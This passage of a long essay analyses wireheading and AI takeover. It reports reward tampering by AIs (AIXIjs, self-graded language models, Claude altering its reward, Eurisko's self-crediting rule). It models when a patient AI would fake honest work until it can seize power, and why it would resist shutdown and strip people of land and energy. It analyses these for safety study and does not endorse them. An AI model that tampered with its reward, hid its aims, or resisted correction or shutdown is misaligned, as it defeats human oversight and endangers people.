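The result also depends on assumptions that may not hold for long. One is that changing the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own later choices. That fails if others can read the function and treat the agent differently because of it. And the design doesn't stop an agent from fooling the camera that supplies the function's input. Everitt and colleagues treat that as a separate problem with its own remedies, and conclude that the right combination of remedies can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

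They also consider agents that treat the user's corrections as evidence of what the user really wants. Such an agent has no reason to falsify the evidence, but it has a reason to collect more, and they warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

### What experiments have found

A simple program called AIXIjs demonstrates wireheading. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built approximations of AIXI that run in a web browser and explore a ten-by-ten maze. One square in the maze dispenses rewards. In one version, another square lets the agent change its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number the program can safely handle, about $10^{16}$.

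The agent could plan only six steps ahead, and at first it searched for the dispenser as usual. As soon as the sensor-changing square came within six steps, it stopped searching and went straight to the square. After that it no longer pursued anything useful, since every action brought the same enormous reward. Aslanides designed the agent to maximise reward, so the demonstration doesn't show whether training would produce such an agent. It does show that whether an agent seizes its reward depends heavily on how far ahead it can plan, because this one ignored the square while it was out of range.

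Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds, and training made an answer more likely if it earned more reward than the recent average.

In one version, the reward came from an outside measure of the answer's quality. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the last, the model's grade was the reward.

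When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while the quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, quality was about 0.20. The gap between the grade and the real quality of summaries averaged about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, and about 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control of the reward added roughly another 0.37. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the models controlled the reward. A system can wirehead and still do its job, since Mistral got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

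Africa and Ting also prove that wireheading is the best policy if an action that guarantees the full reward of 1 is always available. If honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ per step, the agent loses at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ by doing one step of it, however patient the agent is.

When the grade was the reward, the reward didn't depend on the summary, so training didn't encourage the models to write good ones. Training also made high grades more common simply because they came before high rewards. A model could learn to write "1.0" without knowing that the number was a reward, let alone wanting it. The results therefore don't contradict Turner, but they do show that a system can come to produce its own reward without planning to.

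Larger models often game their tasks. Some language models from 2025, asked to write a program that passes a set of tests, just wrote the expected answers into it. An agent that edits the tests comes closer to tampering. Clear cases of models rewriting their own reward are much rarer. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, training that rewarded a series of less serious tricks led its model Claude to alter its own reward function in well under 1 per cent of trials.

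### When one part captures the rest

A system can also wirehead because one of its parts does. An early case occurred in Eurisko, a self-improving program created by Douglas Lenat. Eurisko rated the worth of each of its rules, and raised a rule's rating when it contributed to a valuable discovery. One new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually worked out that the rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a promising discovery.

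He found such tricks hard to prevent, because the rules could change any part of the program, including his safeguards. In the end he stopped them from changing a small part of the code. The tricks arose without any intent, because Eurisko kept whatever scored well, and a rule that was credited with other rules' work scored very well.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has described how something similar could happen in an AI that should be immune as a whole. Suppose the factory AI is a utility agent with separate parts that suggest plans, predict their results, rate those results by the number of sound products, and pick the plan with the best rating. Its engineers then make the plan-picking part far more capable than the others. If that part's task is to get high ratings, it might start to pick plans that will make the rating part give higher ratings later. Eventually it might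 rewire the rating part and then protect it to keep the ratings high. The AI's official goal would still be to make sound products, but one of its parts would be treating that goal as a reward signal.

One reader of Armstrong's argument asked why anyone would train the picking part to optimize for future ratings. If its task is only to choose well now, it gains nothing by corrupting tomorrow's ratings. That seems right, and it means the danger depends on how far ahead each part is trained to plan. A ruler that builds its own parts could keep them short-sighted, but it would have to do so for every part that could tamper with the ratings, and a system that manages a mine for fifty years can hardly be short-sighted.

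### Why it would not have stopped before taking power

An AI prone to wireheading might do it long before it rules anything. The agent in AIXIjs headed for the sensor-changing square at the first opportunity and was useless from then on. A company would retrain or switch off a model that behaved like that, so wireheaders would never become powerful, and any AI that did take over would care about something else. One of the interviewers pressed Cohen on this, saying it must be easier for an AI to change a line of its own code than to conquer the world.

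Cohen agrees that it is easier but doesn't think it would be enough. If the AI sets its reward to the maximum and does nothing else, people will notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day, and the reward will stop. An AI that wants a high reward for a very long time must also prevent anyone from interfering. The interviewer suggested that it could just seal itself in with its sheet of paper, and Cohen asked, "But what if a comet comes?" A pure maximiser would acquire more resources if they would raise its chance of keeping the reward from 99.9999 per cent to 99.99999 per cent.

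Africa and Ting's proof assumes that the wireheading action is available at every step, which isn't true while people can still shut the AI down. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns the AI a reward of 0.6 per step. If it seizes the signal now, it will get 1 per step for ten steps before people shut it down. If it instead works honestly for 1,000 steps and then tries to take over, it will have a 90 per cent chance of getting 1 per step from then on and a 10 per cent chance of getting nothing. As before, the discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much weight later rewards get.

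| Plan | Value if $\gamma=0.9$ | Value if $\gamma=0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the signal now | 6.5 | 10 |
| Work honestly for ever | 6 | 6,000 |
| Work honestly, then take over | 6 | 8,700 |

A short-sighted AI would seize its reward signal at once and companies would catch it early, while a far-sighted one would do its job until it could take power. Both views are therefore right about some wireheaders, but the ones that reached power would be the patient ones. Until then, a patient wireheader would look like any other good worker, so a clean record would be weak evidence that an AI doesn't care about its reward.

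In this example, a takeover beats honest work only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent, because honest work already brings 60 per cent of the full reward. An AI that received 0.99 per step for honest work would need a chance above 99 per cent. Rewarding honest work more generously might therefore keep an AI honest for longer, though not once a takeover was almost sure to succeed.

An AI could also start wireheading only after it took power. While engineers are watching, putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera is a risky experiment, and an AI that has never tried it may not know whether it cares about the products or the number. Once it rules, the experiment carries almost no risk. It might also make the discovery by accident. Suppose that three hundred years into its rule, a camera in one of its factories freezes on an image of a full production line. The line stands idle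 for a month, and the reward stays at its maximum. An AI that had only ever wanted products would fix the camera, but one that had never settled whether it cared about the products or the number would have learned that it can get the maximum reward without running the factory.

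## What a ruler that controls its own reward would do next

Once an AI knows that it can keep its reward at the maximum without running the factory, it has no further reason to run it. Some writers on wireheading predict that the AI would then become inactive, like an addict who neglects everything except the drug. Others predict that it would stay as capable as before and use all its resources to protect the signal.

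### The addict and the fortress

Turchin and Denkenberger write that an AI that hacks its reward will either stop all outside activity or build ever larger blocks of memory to hold a larger reward number. In *AGI and Wireheading*, a debate on the forum of the AI company Numenta, one participant predicts that an AI able to edit its own mind would get itself addicted to some easy reward, and would then be no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug addict. A ruler like that would take no more land or energy from people, but it would also stop managing whatever it managed for them.

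University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of work by Cohen and his co-authors, explains that the AI would become hooked on controlling its sensors, like an addict, but that the stimulus need not impair its thinking as heroin does. It would still choose its actions very effectively, and would use them to make sure that nothing ever interfered with its reward. In *Reward button alignment*, the researcher Steven Byrnes similarly expects that an AI hooked on a button that people press would be motivated to seize the button and wipe out humanity so that nobody could switch it off. Everitt and colleagues call an AI whose only aim is to keep receiving its score a survival agent, and compare it to a computer virus, a very simple program of this kind that can already be hard to stop.

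Which prediction fits depends largely on how the AI chooses its actions. A planner can foresee that a power cut in two hundred years would end its reward, so it starts protecting the power supply now. An AI that acts on habit has no such reason to protect it. In the training that Africa and Ting used, an action becomes more likely only if it gets more reward than the recent average, which no action can do once every step gets the maximum. The AI's habits would then stop changing, including the habit of holding the signal, and it would look much like the addict. But conquering the world takes a lot of planning, so a ruling AI is more likely to be a planner.

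Cohen and Hutter suggest in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) that an AI may need control over all existing infrastructure to wirehead successfully for long. A ruling AI already has that control, so the important question for the people living under it is whether it would want more.

### What a little more security is worth

Suppose that the seized signal delivers a reward of 1 at every step, and that at each step there is a chance $\delta$ that something ends it for good. The signal survives $k$ steps with probability $(1-\delta)^k$, and the AI gives a reward $k$ steps away the weight $\gamma^k$. The total it expects is therefore

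$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\bigl(\gamma(1-\delta)\bigr)^k=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

A risk of interruption has the same effect as extra impatience. With perfect security, the total would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is a million if $\gamma$ is 0.999999. The table shows how much the AI gains by making the signal ten times safer, and how large a one-time risk of losing everything it would accept to get that improvement.

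| Risk per step, before and after | Total before | Total after | Gain | Largest one-off risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million, 1 in 10 million | 500,000 | 909,000 | 82% | 45% |
| 1 in a billion, 1 in 10 billion | 999,001 | 999,900 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 1 in a trillion, 1 in 10 trillion | 999,999.0 | 999,999.9 | 0.00009% | 0.00009% |

The gains shrink quickly because the AI discounts the future by one part in a million per step, and a much smaller risk adds little to that. How soon this happens depends on the length of a step. If a step is a year, this AI cares about the next million years or so. If a step is a second, a reward twelve days away counts about a third as much as one now. With one-second steps, an AI that cared about the next million years would need a $\gamma$ within about $3\times10^{-14}$ of 1. For that AI, cutting the risk from one in a trillion to one in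 ten trillion would multiply the total nearly eightfold.

The AI would take over all the world's farmland for a gain of only 0.09 per cent, because it has no other use for the land. It expects a reward of 999,001 if it leaves the land to farmers and 999,900 if it uses the land to protect the signal. In his Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says that people feel that spending energy is bad, but that it isn't clear how to build this into an agent that picks whatever maximises its reward. A participant in the Numenta debate compares the AI to a chess player who is almost certain to win but still takes a pawn, because it is her move and no other move is better.

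Another participant objects that killing everyone would waste effort. The AI could kill the first person who reached for the off switch and threaten the rest, and after perhaps a few hundred deaths people would leave it alone. An efficient ruler probably would do this first, and people might live under such a threat for a long time. But threats would protect the AI only from people, and Cohen and Hutter, writing in The Conversation, also list asteroids and cosmic rays as dangers. The AI would turn to these next, and would then compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth. According to the Oxford summary, nothing would be left for growing food. People could starve even if the AI no longer considered them a danger.

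*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI turning most resources into infrastructure for its goal at people's expense. Turchin and Denkenberger write that an AI doing this kind of heavy engineering might cover the Earth's surface with solar cells or spoil the atmosphere with rocket exhaust. It might even take the planet apart, because geology has concentrated many elements here that are hard to mine elsewhere in the Solar System. They think an AI is less likely to kill people for the atoms in their bodies, since living people might be somewhat useful to it.

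A ruler made up of several AIs, each with its own reward signal, would probably be no gentler. Cohen expects such AIs to cooperate, because most measures that protect one signal, such as a system for deflecting comets, also protect the others.

### When expansion stops paying

An AI that cares only about the near future gains little from a fortress. With $\gamma=0.9$, cutting the risk from one in a million to one in ten million adds only 0.00008 to the total. If building the fortress interrupted the reward for even one step, the AI would refuse to build it. The far-sighted AI would give up about 900 steps of reward even for the improvement in the table's middle row. A short-sighted ruler would leave distant land alone and use only the energy needed to keep the signal running now, though it would still attack anyone about to cut the cable.

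Few people expect to be lucky enough to get a short-sighted AI. Cohen's argument assumes that very advanced agents will find it worthwhile to experiment with their reward signal, which might not be true of short-sighted ones. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he gives deliberately optimistic estimates of how often each of his assumptions will fail, yet he puts only a 3 per cent chance on this one failing for at least nine in ten such agents. A short-sighted AI would also probably never have come to power.

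Expansion can also be dangerous in itself. A new reactor might explode, or a redesigned computer might fail to start. The AI should go ahead only if

$$q<1-\frac{V_{\text{before}}}{V_{\text{after}}},$$

where $q$ is the chance that the project destroys the signal and the two values of $V$ are the totals in the table. An AI with a shaky hold on its signal would accept nearly even odds of disaster. Once the risk is down to one in a trillion per step, it would refuse a project with even a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong. Cohen makes a similar point about an AI that is already almost certain of its reward. Things that nobody has done before, such as breaking apart the computer it runs on, become less attractive.

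This kind of caution could spare some land, but it doesn't favour people in particular. For a ruler that has fenced off a million fields, fencing off another is not a dangerous experiment, but leaving it to people who might build something on it carries a risk. The AI would avoid exotic physics long before it avoided ordinary construction. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would stop sooner, because it judges an action by the worst result that any theory it takes seriously predicts. But they designed that agent to see little value in tampering with its signal in the first place.

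An AI might also settle for "good enough", for example by accepting any plan worth at least 999,000. It reaches that level when the risk falls to about one in a billion per step, after which it needs no more land or energy. However, a plan to pave over the Earth is also worth at least 999,000, so the AI may choose it. To protect people, its makers would have to add a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, such as picking the one that changes the world least. A participant in the Numenta debate calls this a reasonable line of research but doesn't think anybody has found a reliable way to build such an AI.

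### Rewards with and without a ceiling

So far we have assumed that the reward can't go above 1. If it has no upper limit, the ruler gains more by making the number bigger than by making it safer. A memory of $n$ bits can hold whole numbers up to $2^n-1$, so every added bit doubles the largest possible reward. Aslanides built a sensor-changing agent in JavaScript, and its reward stopped at about $10^{16}$ only because JavaScript can't safely handle whole numbers of more than 53 bits. A gigabyte of memory could hold a number with more than two billion digits.

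If the far-sighted AI faces a one-in-a-million risk at each step, perfect security would double its total reward, and so would one extra bit of memory. Ten extra bits would multiply the total by 1,024, so the AI would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying itself to get them. An AI with a ceiling on its reward grows more careful as it becomes more secure, but one without a ceiling will take almost any gamble if the prize is big enough. It would want land and minerals for memory, and energy to run it, and more of them would always be useful. People would lose their land to it, as they would to the fortress builder, and would live under a ruler that repeatedly risked its own existence and everything it controlled.

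An accident of programming could end this. The standard computer format for fractional numbers includes a special value for infinity. If the AI could set its reward to that value, every plan with any chance of keeping it there would have the same infinite expected total, and the AI would have no reason to build anything more. Similarly, if its program reads only the first 64 bits of the reward, a larger memory would not increase its reward unless the AI also rewrote that part of the program.

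If a ruling AI's reward can only be 0 or 1, it has no incentive to build memory, but it still has an incentive to build defenses. Its expected reward at each step is the probability that the signal is still 1, so the formula for the value of security stays the same. It would compete for land and energy just as an AI with a reward anywhere between 0 and 1 would.

A reward that arrives only once would make more difference. If the AI received a single reward of 1 on a fixed date, it would guard the signal until then, and afterwards nothing it did could change its total. Any people still alive could then take back their land, unless the AI kept guarding its records in case it was wrong about having received the reward.

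### An AI that doesn't mind if people switch it off

An AI that has rewritten its goal may become a survival agent or may not mind being shut down, depending partly on whether its new utility function still counts the steps after a shutdown. If those steps don't count, a shutdown deprives the AI of all the utility it would have gained later, so it becomes a survival agent. If the function is "return 1" for every possible history, including those in which the AI no longer exists, the total is $1/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the risk $\delta$ is, so the AI gains nothing by making itself more secure.

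The scale of the rewards can have the same effect. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that an ideal agent that knows how its world works will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seek it if they are never positive. In the paper's model, death counts as a reward of zero from then on, which is the worst possible result on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best on a scale from −1 to 0. An AI on the negative scale that held its signal at the maximum would get zero forever, the same as if it were dead. It would have no reason to resist a shutdown, though it would probably have sought one long before it came to rule the world.

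A limit on the total reward works too, unlike a limit on the reward per step. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studies agents whose needs build up over time and that earn reward by relieving them. If $D_t$ measures how unmet the needs are at step $t$, the reward is $D_t-D_{t+1}$. The intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added up, so the total is $D_0-D_T$, which can never exceed the need the agent started with. A ruler that ran only on such a reward and had reset its needs to zero could gain nothing by existing longer.

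AIs like these would leave farmland and power stations alone, and people could switch the AIs off. But they would have no more reason to keep the water running than to cut it off, so people who depended on them might still be in serious trouble.

### A signal that damages the AI's thinking

A drug can flood a person's brain with dopamine, a chemical the brain uses for reward and, apparently, for ordinary thought. A participant in the Numenta debate suggests that this is why an intense high makes clear thinking impossible. An AI with the same weakness would be too confused to defend itself, and anyone could turn it off. The participant adds that engineers might well build AIs without this weakness.

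Metoyer's experiments come closest to testing this. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs at once. Agents with this action learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. The agents with the reset action usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door, and wandered until time ran out.

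The agents that failed earned about 0.7, which was not the best they could do. On every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and then completing the task. The failed agents did not reset their needs constantly either. They used the reset action between 6 and 27 per cent of the time, depending on the settings, compared with 14 per cent for random choice among their seven actions.

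Penalizing each reset largely solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 runs learned the task, but a penalty of 0.01 fixed only 3. A ruler that controls its own reward could remove the penalty.

The agents in these experiments had the reset action from the start, and most never learned the task. Only 7 of 77 runs showed the pattern Metoyer had predicted, in which the agent partly learns the task and then loses it. The experiments therefore don't show that easy reward destroys skills an agent already has. A ruling AI would already have learned to plan, win and govern before it took control of its reward signal.

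If the signal did impair a ruler, it might still be dangerous. Metoyer's agents kept acting, nearly at random, for more than 600 steps at a time. An impaired ruler would have no plan to take anybody's land or energy, but it would still send confused orders to the power stations, the dams and the army.

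## What would happen to people when the ruler fails

A ruling AI's failure can help or harm people only if some are still alive when it happens. A caretaker AI would keep them alive on purpose. An indifferent AI might kill them long before it failed, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

### Why a ruler might kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the researcher Nate Soares gives two reasons why an indifferent AI would kill everyone. The first is that living things contain energy the AI could burn. Having a bigger source, such as the Sun, wouldn't make it spare them, because it could use both, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect that energy, anything it hadn't burned would freeze. The second is that people who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might be able to challenge the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching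 all of them forever.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that these reasons are weak for an AI that is firmly in control. He guesses that killing everyone would add between a trillionth and a billionth to its resources. Another commenter points out that a secure ruler could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, since the guards would use few resources compared with the person's food. Christiano worries more that an AI expanding its industry as fast as it could would ruin the climate and kill people as a side effect. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by something closer to a month than a year.

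An AI might also kill people to take over. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of the population on average, even if the AI's later growth killed no one else. A weak AI has more reason to kill than one strong enough to win without killing. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, likewise considers an AI most dangerous while it is young. Anyone alive under an established ruler has therefore already survived one of the most dangerous periods.

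### Why it might spare them

Keeping people alive would use almost none of a powerful AI's resources. Turchin calculates that space stations for all of humanity, at ten tonnes of material per person, would take less than one part in 100 billion of the easily accessible solid material in the Solar System.

An AI would not necessarily spare people just because doing so took few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky considers an AI that builds a shell around the Sun to collect its energy. If the AI left a hole so that daylight could reach the Earth, it would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy. Yudkowsky compares this to Bernard Arnault, who has 170 billion dollars but doesn't give a stranger 77 dollars, the same share of his wealth, just because he can afford it.

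People couldn't count on buying the sunlight they need either. Economists have shown that a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at making everything, but it might gain more by taking the other country's land. If a field could either feed a worker who makes one product a day for the factory AI or hold solar panels that power machines making ten, the AI would gain more from the panels.

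So the dispute is about whether the AI would care about people at all. Christiano thinks it could easily care a little. He notes that most societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources (about 100 dollars a year for all of humanity) on goals such as protecting the environment or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. An AI with preferences as messy as people's might spend as large a share on people. Soares answers that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. He adds that an AI with a slight interest in something like people might replace them with a version it liked better.

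Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI would have some slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, partly because others, such as alien civilisations, might offer it something in return. One reader of his notes put the chance at no more than 15 per cent. A slight motive might not be enough, because the AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay or might never get round to such a small priority. Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people would die after a takeover, and that there is a 25 per cent chance of nobody being left within 300 years. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

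People might also be useful to the AI, at least at first. If it killed everyone before its machines could maintain and replace themselves, it would soon stop working too. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about when AI could manage without people. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

Once the AI can manage without people, the arguments that they are useful to it become more speculative. Turchin suggests that they might help the AI bargain with aliens, and that sparing them lets it change its mind later, since killing them can't be undone. He addresses his essay to future AIs and gives it about a 1 per cent chance of persuading them. *An appeal to AI superintelligence* grants that usefulness may justify keeping some people, but far fewer than are alive today.

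An AI that wanted to keep people alive might still not leave the Earth intact. According to Turchin, the planet contains about half of the easily available solid material in the inner Solar System, so a ruler that built mainly there would lose a lot of material by sparing it. Greenblatt instead compares the Earth with everything the AI could eventually reach in the universe, of which it is a tiny fraction. A ruler that planned to expand far beyond the Solar System might therefore be more likely to spare the Earth than one that planned to stay.

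The cheaper ways of sparing people also make them more dependent on the ruler. The costs here are Greenblatt's rough guesses, as shares of what the AI could eventually reach:

| What the ruler preserves | Cost | What people would need if it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| People and a livable Earth | Less than a billionth | Food, water and power |
| People in shelters on a ruined Earth | Less than that | Breathable air as well, from machines they can repair |
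| Only digital copies of people's minds | Perhaps a trillionth | Computers and electricity at every moment |

Greenblatt counts people who agree to become digital copies as survivors of the takeover, but the copies would stop running when the ruler's computers did.

### Whether failure comes in time

Under an indifferent ruler, people's survival is partly a race between its growth and its failure. Suppose that in each year there is a chance $a$ that the growth makes the Earth uninhabitable, and a chance $f$ that the ruler fails. If both chances stay constant, the probability that the failure comes first is

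$$\int_0^\infty f\,e^{-(a+f)t}\,dt=\frac{f}{a+f}.$$

People must then survive the failure, so the result has to be multiplied by their chance of doing that, $q$. The numbers in this table are only illustrations, with $q$ set at one half:

| Ruler | Earth becomes uninhabitable, per year | Ruler fails, per year | Failure comes first | People outlive the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
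| Indifferent | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 33% | 17% |
| Caretaker | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 50% |
| Caretaker | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 99.99% | 50% |

An indifferent ruler has to be very unreliable before its failure offers people much of a chance. Under a caretaker, the failure rate makes almost no difference, because people will probably be alive whenever the failure comes. Their chance of outliving the caretaker depends on $q$, the chance that they survive its failure. If $q$ were 5 per cent instead of 50, their chance of outliving the caretaker would also fall to 5 per cent.

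An extinction risk of 1 in 50 a year may be too pessimistic. Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction over 300 years is about 1 in 1,000 a year. At that rate, a ruler with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year would have a 9 per cent chance of failing before people died out. The risk would probably also fall over time, because much of it comes from the early rush to build, and Turchin argues that the Earth matters less to an AI as it colonises more of space. If the risk of 1 in 50 lasted only for the first century, about 14 per cent of such rulers would fail while people were still alive, compared with 0.5 per cent if it never ended. The survivors' descendants might then wait thousands of years for the failure, and would probably have come to see the ruler as permanent.

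### When the supplies stop

Suppose an AI caretaker runs everything and one day it crashes. Electricity would fail first, and most pumps, refrigerators and communications would stop with it. Patients who need dialysis or insulin might die within days or weeks. If the AI also controlled people's brain implants, those could malfunction as soon as it crashed.

Food would last a little longer. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* that the world's present stocks could feed everyone for about six months. A ruler that delivered food just as it was needed might keep much smaller stocks.

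Nobody has studied the collapse of an AI government, but researchers have studied long power failures. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, consider a worldwide failure caused by solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, cyberattacks or a deadly pandemic. They note that the large transformers in electricity grids are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce. Even with factories working, that is longer than the food would last.

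Researchers built a statistical model of how crop yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then used it to estimate yields without those inputs. In the first year, when farmers could still use stored diesel and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser, yields of the four main crops would fall by 15 to 37 per cent. Once the stores ran out, rice yields would be down by 35 per cent, soybeans by 42 per cent, and wheat and maize by 48 per cent. Heavily industrialised regions such as Central Europe could lose 75 per cent. Most of Africa would lose far less, because its farmers use fewer of these inputs now.

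People could make up much of the loss by eating crops they now feed to animals or turn into fuel. García Martínez and colleagues report that if all crops went to people, the calorie supply would rise by about 70 per cent. After the yield losses, that would leave between $0.52\times1.7\approx0.88$ and $0.65\times1.7\approx1.1$ times today's supply. This might be just about enough, provided somebody could move the food to where people were.

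Cole et al. (2016), in *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled*, conclude more hopefully that non-industrial methods could feed everyone several times over. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a case study of Palmerston North in New Zealand, stresses that when fuel and transport are scarce, food has to grow near the people who eat it. That is a serious problem for any large city.

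People could also survive on food made in factories instead of on farms. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that the United States could probably feed itself this way if it had some warning. But this requires working factories and supply chains, which people would lose if the ruler had been running them and stopped.

### What the ruler's subjects would have forgotten

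All these studies are about people like those alive today, and a caretaker's subjects would probably fare worse. In Moersdorf and colleagues' scenario, tractors still run for the first year, which gives farmers time to make hand tools, train oxen and learn new methods. If the ruler's tractors moved only on its orders, farmers would not have that year, and people would face the larger losses at once.

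Farmers might also lack seed, because many in industrial countries buy it new instead of saving their own. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that companies produce for a single high-yielding season, so seed saved from the crop might do badly. The model does not account for seed supply or farmers' knowledge, so Moersdorf and colleagues expect real losses to be larger.

One suggestion is that small farms that still use traditional methods could teach everyone else. But after three hundred years under a ruler that grew all the food, there might be no such farms left. Instructions would help if people had them on paper, but they can't replace years of practice at judging soil or keeping a sick ox alive. A beginner who ruins the first harvest may starve before the next planting.

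An AI that provides well for people could make its own failure deadlier by letting the population grow beyond what people could feed without it. Suppose it supports 50 billion people in comfort. If farming without industry could feed between seven and nine billion, as the calculation above suggests, more than 80 per cent would starve even if the survivors farmed perfectly and shared everything. Turchin and Denkenberger argue more generally that the more advanced a ruling AI becomes, the more dangerous it would be if it halted.

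A caretaker AI that foresaw its own failure could prepare people for it by storing several years of food, keeping some villages farming by hand, and building tractors and pumps that work without it. It would have a reason to do this if its goal were for people to live well, including after it fails, but not if its goal were to look after people itself.

### Machines that keep going

Turchin and Denkenberger warn that some robots could go on working without central supervision after the ruler stops, and develop dangerous behaviour. Military drones might start wars, and machines that copy themselves might spread out of control.

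How long this lasted would depend on whether the machines could repair themselves. A drone that needs spare parts from a factory on another continent would be scrap within a few years. But a ruler that had stopped needing people must have had mines, factories and repair robots that could run without human workers, and some of these might keep running without the ruler too. An automatic mine with its own power plant could keep digging up farmland for decades under its last instructions.

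The guard that an indifferent ruler leaves on Earth to stop people from building a second AI could be the most harmful machine of this kind. If the ruler failed in deep space and the guard didn't detect this, people would live under its ban with nobody to appeal to. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that such a ban would also keep people from using AI against other dangers, like engineered diseases, and might leave them without defences against asteroids. The guard could enforce the ban with only a list of forbidden activities and enough weapons, even if it had no goal of its own.

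### War between the ruler's parts

A ruling AI could also break up into factions that fight one another. Turchin and Denkenberger expect open war between powerful AIs to be the most dangerous kind for people, because its indirect effects could reach the whole surface of the Earth, as those of a nuclear war would.

War would also remove the main reason for an indifferent AI to spare people. A single ruler loses almost nothing by waiting a month, because nobody else can take the resources. But if two factions are each doubling their factories every month, the one that waits will soon face an enemy twice its size. Christiano considers such conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Greenblatt also lists a race between AIs that can't coordinate among the cases where slight regard for people wouldn't be enough.

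People might not be safer even if one side cared about them a great deal. Turchin and Denkenberger describe how an AI that doesn't care about people could threaten to release a deadly virus unless one that does gave way. It could use people as hostages because the other AI valued them. Two factions that both cared about people could also fight. If one valued only people and the other valued all living things, each might see the other's victory as a disaster, though people would probably be fine under either.

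### Another AI in the empty place

Even if the ruler stopped working without a war, another could take over, because the old ruler would no longer be suppressing other AIs. A surviving part of it might expand, an old backup might restart, or a group of people might build something new.

People would have strong reasons to restart an AI ruler that had failed. If a city had three months of food and its engineers could restore the ruler from a backup, few inhabitants would vote to learn farming instead. The restored ruler would supply food again, but it would also regain its power over people and still have whatever fault had stopped it.

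Each new AI ruler would bring back the dangers of a young one, and people would have to survive another takeover. Greenblatt's estimate suggests they would have a 75 per cent chance of surviving the first. If the chance were the same each time, their chance of surviving five takeovers would be about 24 per cent.

### How each kind of failure would reach people

A crash is only one way for a ruler to fail, and most of the others leave its power intact:

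| Failure | Likely effect on people under a caretaker | Who rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or fatal bug | Supplies stop suddenly | Nobody at first |
| Goal drift | Policy changes slowly, perhaps over generations | The same AI |
| Ontological crisis | The AI cares for people in a distorted way, or stops deciding anything | The same AI, unless it is paralysed |
| Wireheading | The AI neglects people, and may take their land and energy to protect its reward | The same AI, unless it becomes inactive |
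| Conflict between its parts | War, with people as victims or hostages | The winner, if there is one |

Slow drift would give people the most time to react but the least warning. If an AI cut food rations by 1 per cent a year, people would notice little change from one year to the next, but after seventy years the rations would have fallen by about half. By then the people who remembered the original rations would be dying out, and the AI would still be strong enough to put down a revolt.

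An AI that cares for people in a distorted way could be worse for them than one that neglects them. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that stimulates people's brains to keep them happy, and another that keeps people in something like a prison so that they can't injure themselves. People under such a ruler would be better fed than after a crash, but they would be less likely to escape.

Expansion would also affect people living under an indifferent ruler. A ruler that had made only as many products as its goal required, and had left the rest of the Earth alone, might start to take farmland once it wanted to protect its reward signal. This would endanger people who had been living safely on land the ruler had not used.

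### When people could take back control

People would have the best chance of recovering control if the ruler, its weapons and its guards all stopped everywhere at once, and if enough people could already feed themselves. They would also need machines they could run and repair, and some way to organise before another AI took over. People who had been farming by hand under an indifferent ruler would meet more of these conditions than the comfortable subjects of a caretaker ruler. Recovery might therefore be easiest after a ruler that had ignored people for its whole reign without destroying what they live on.

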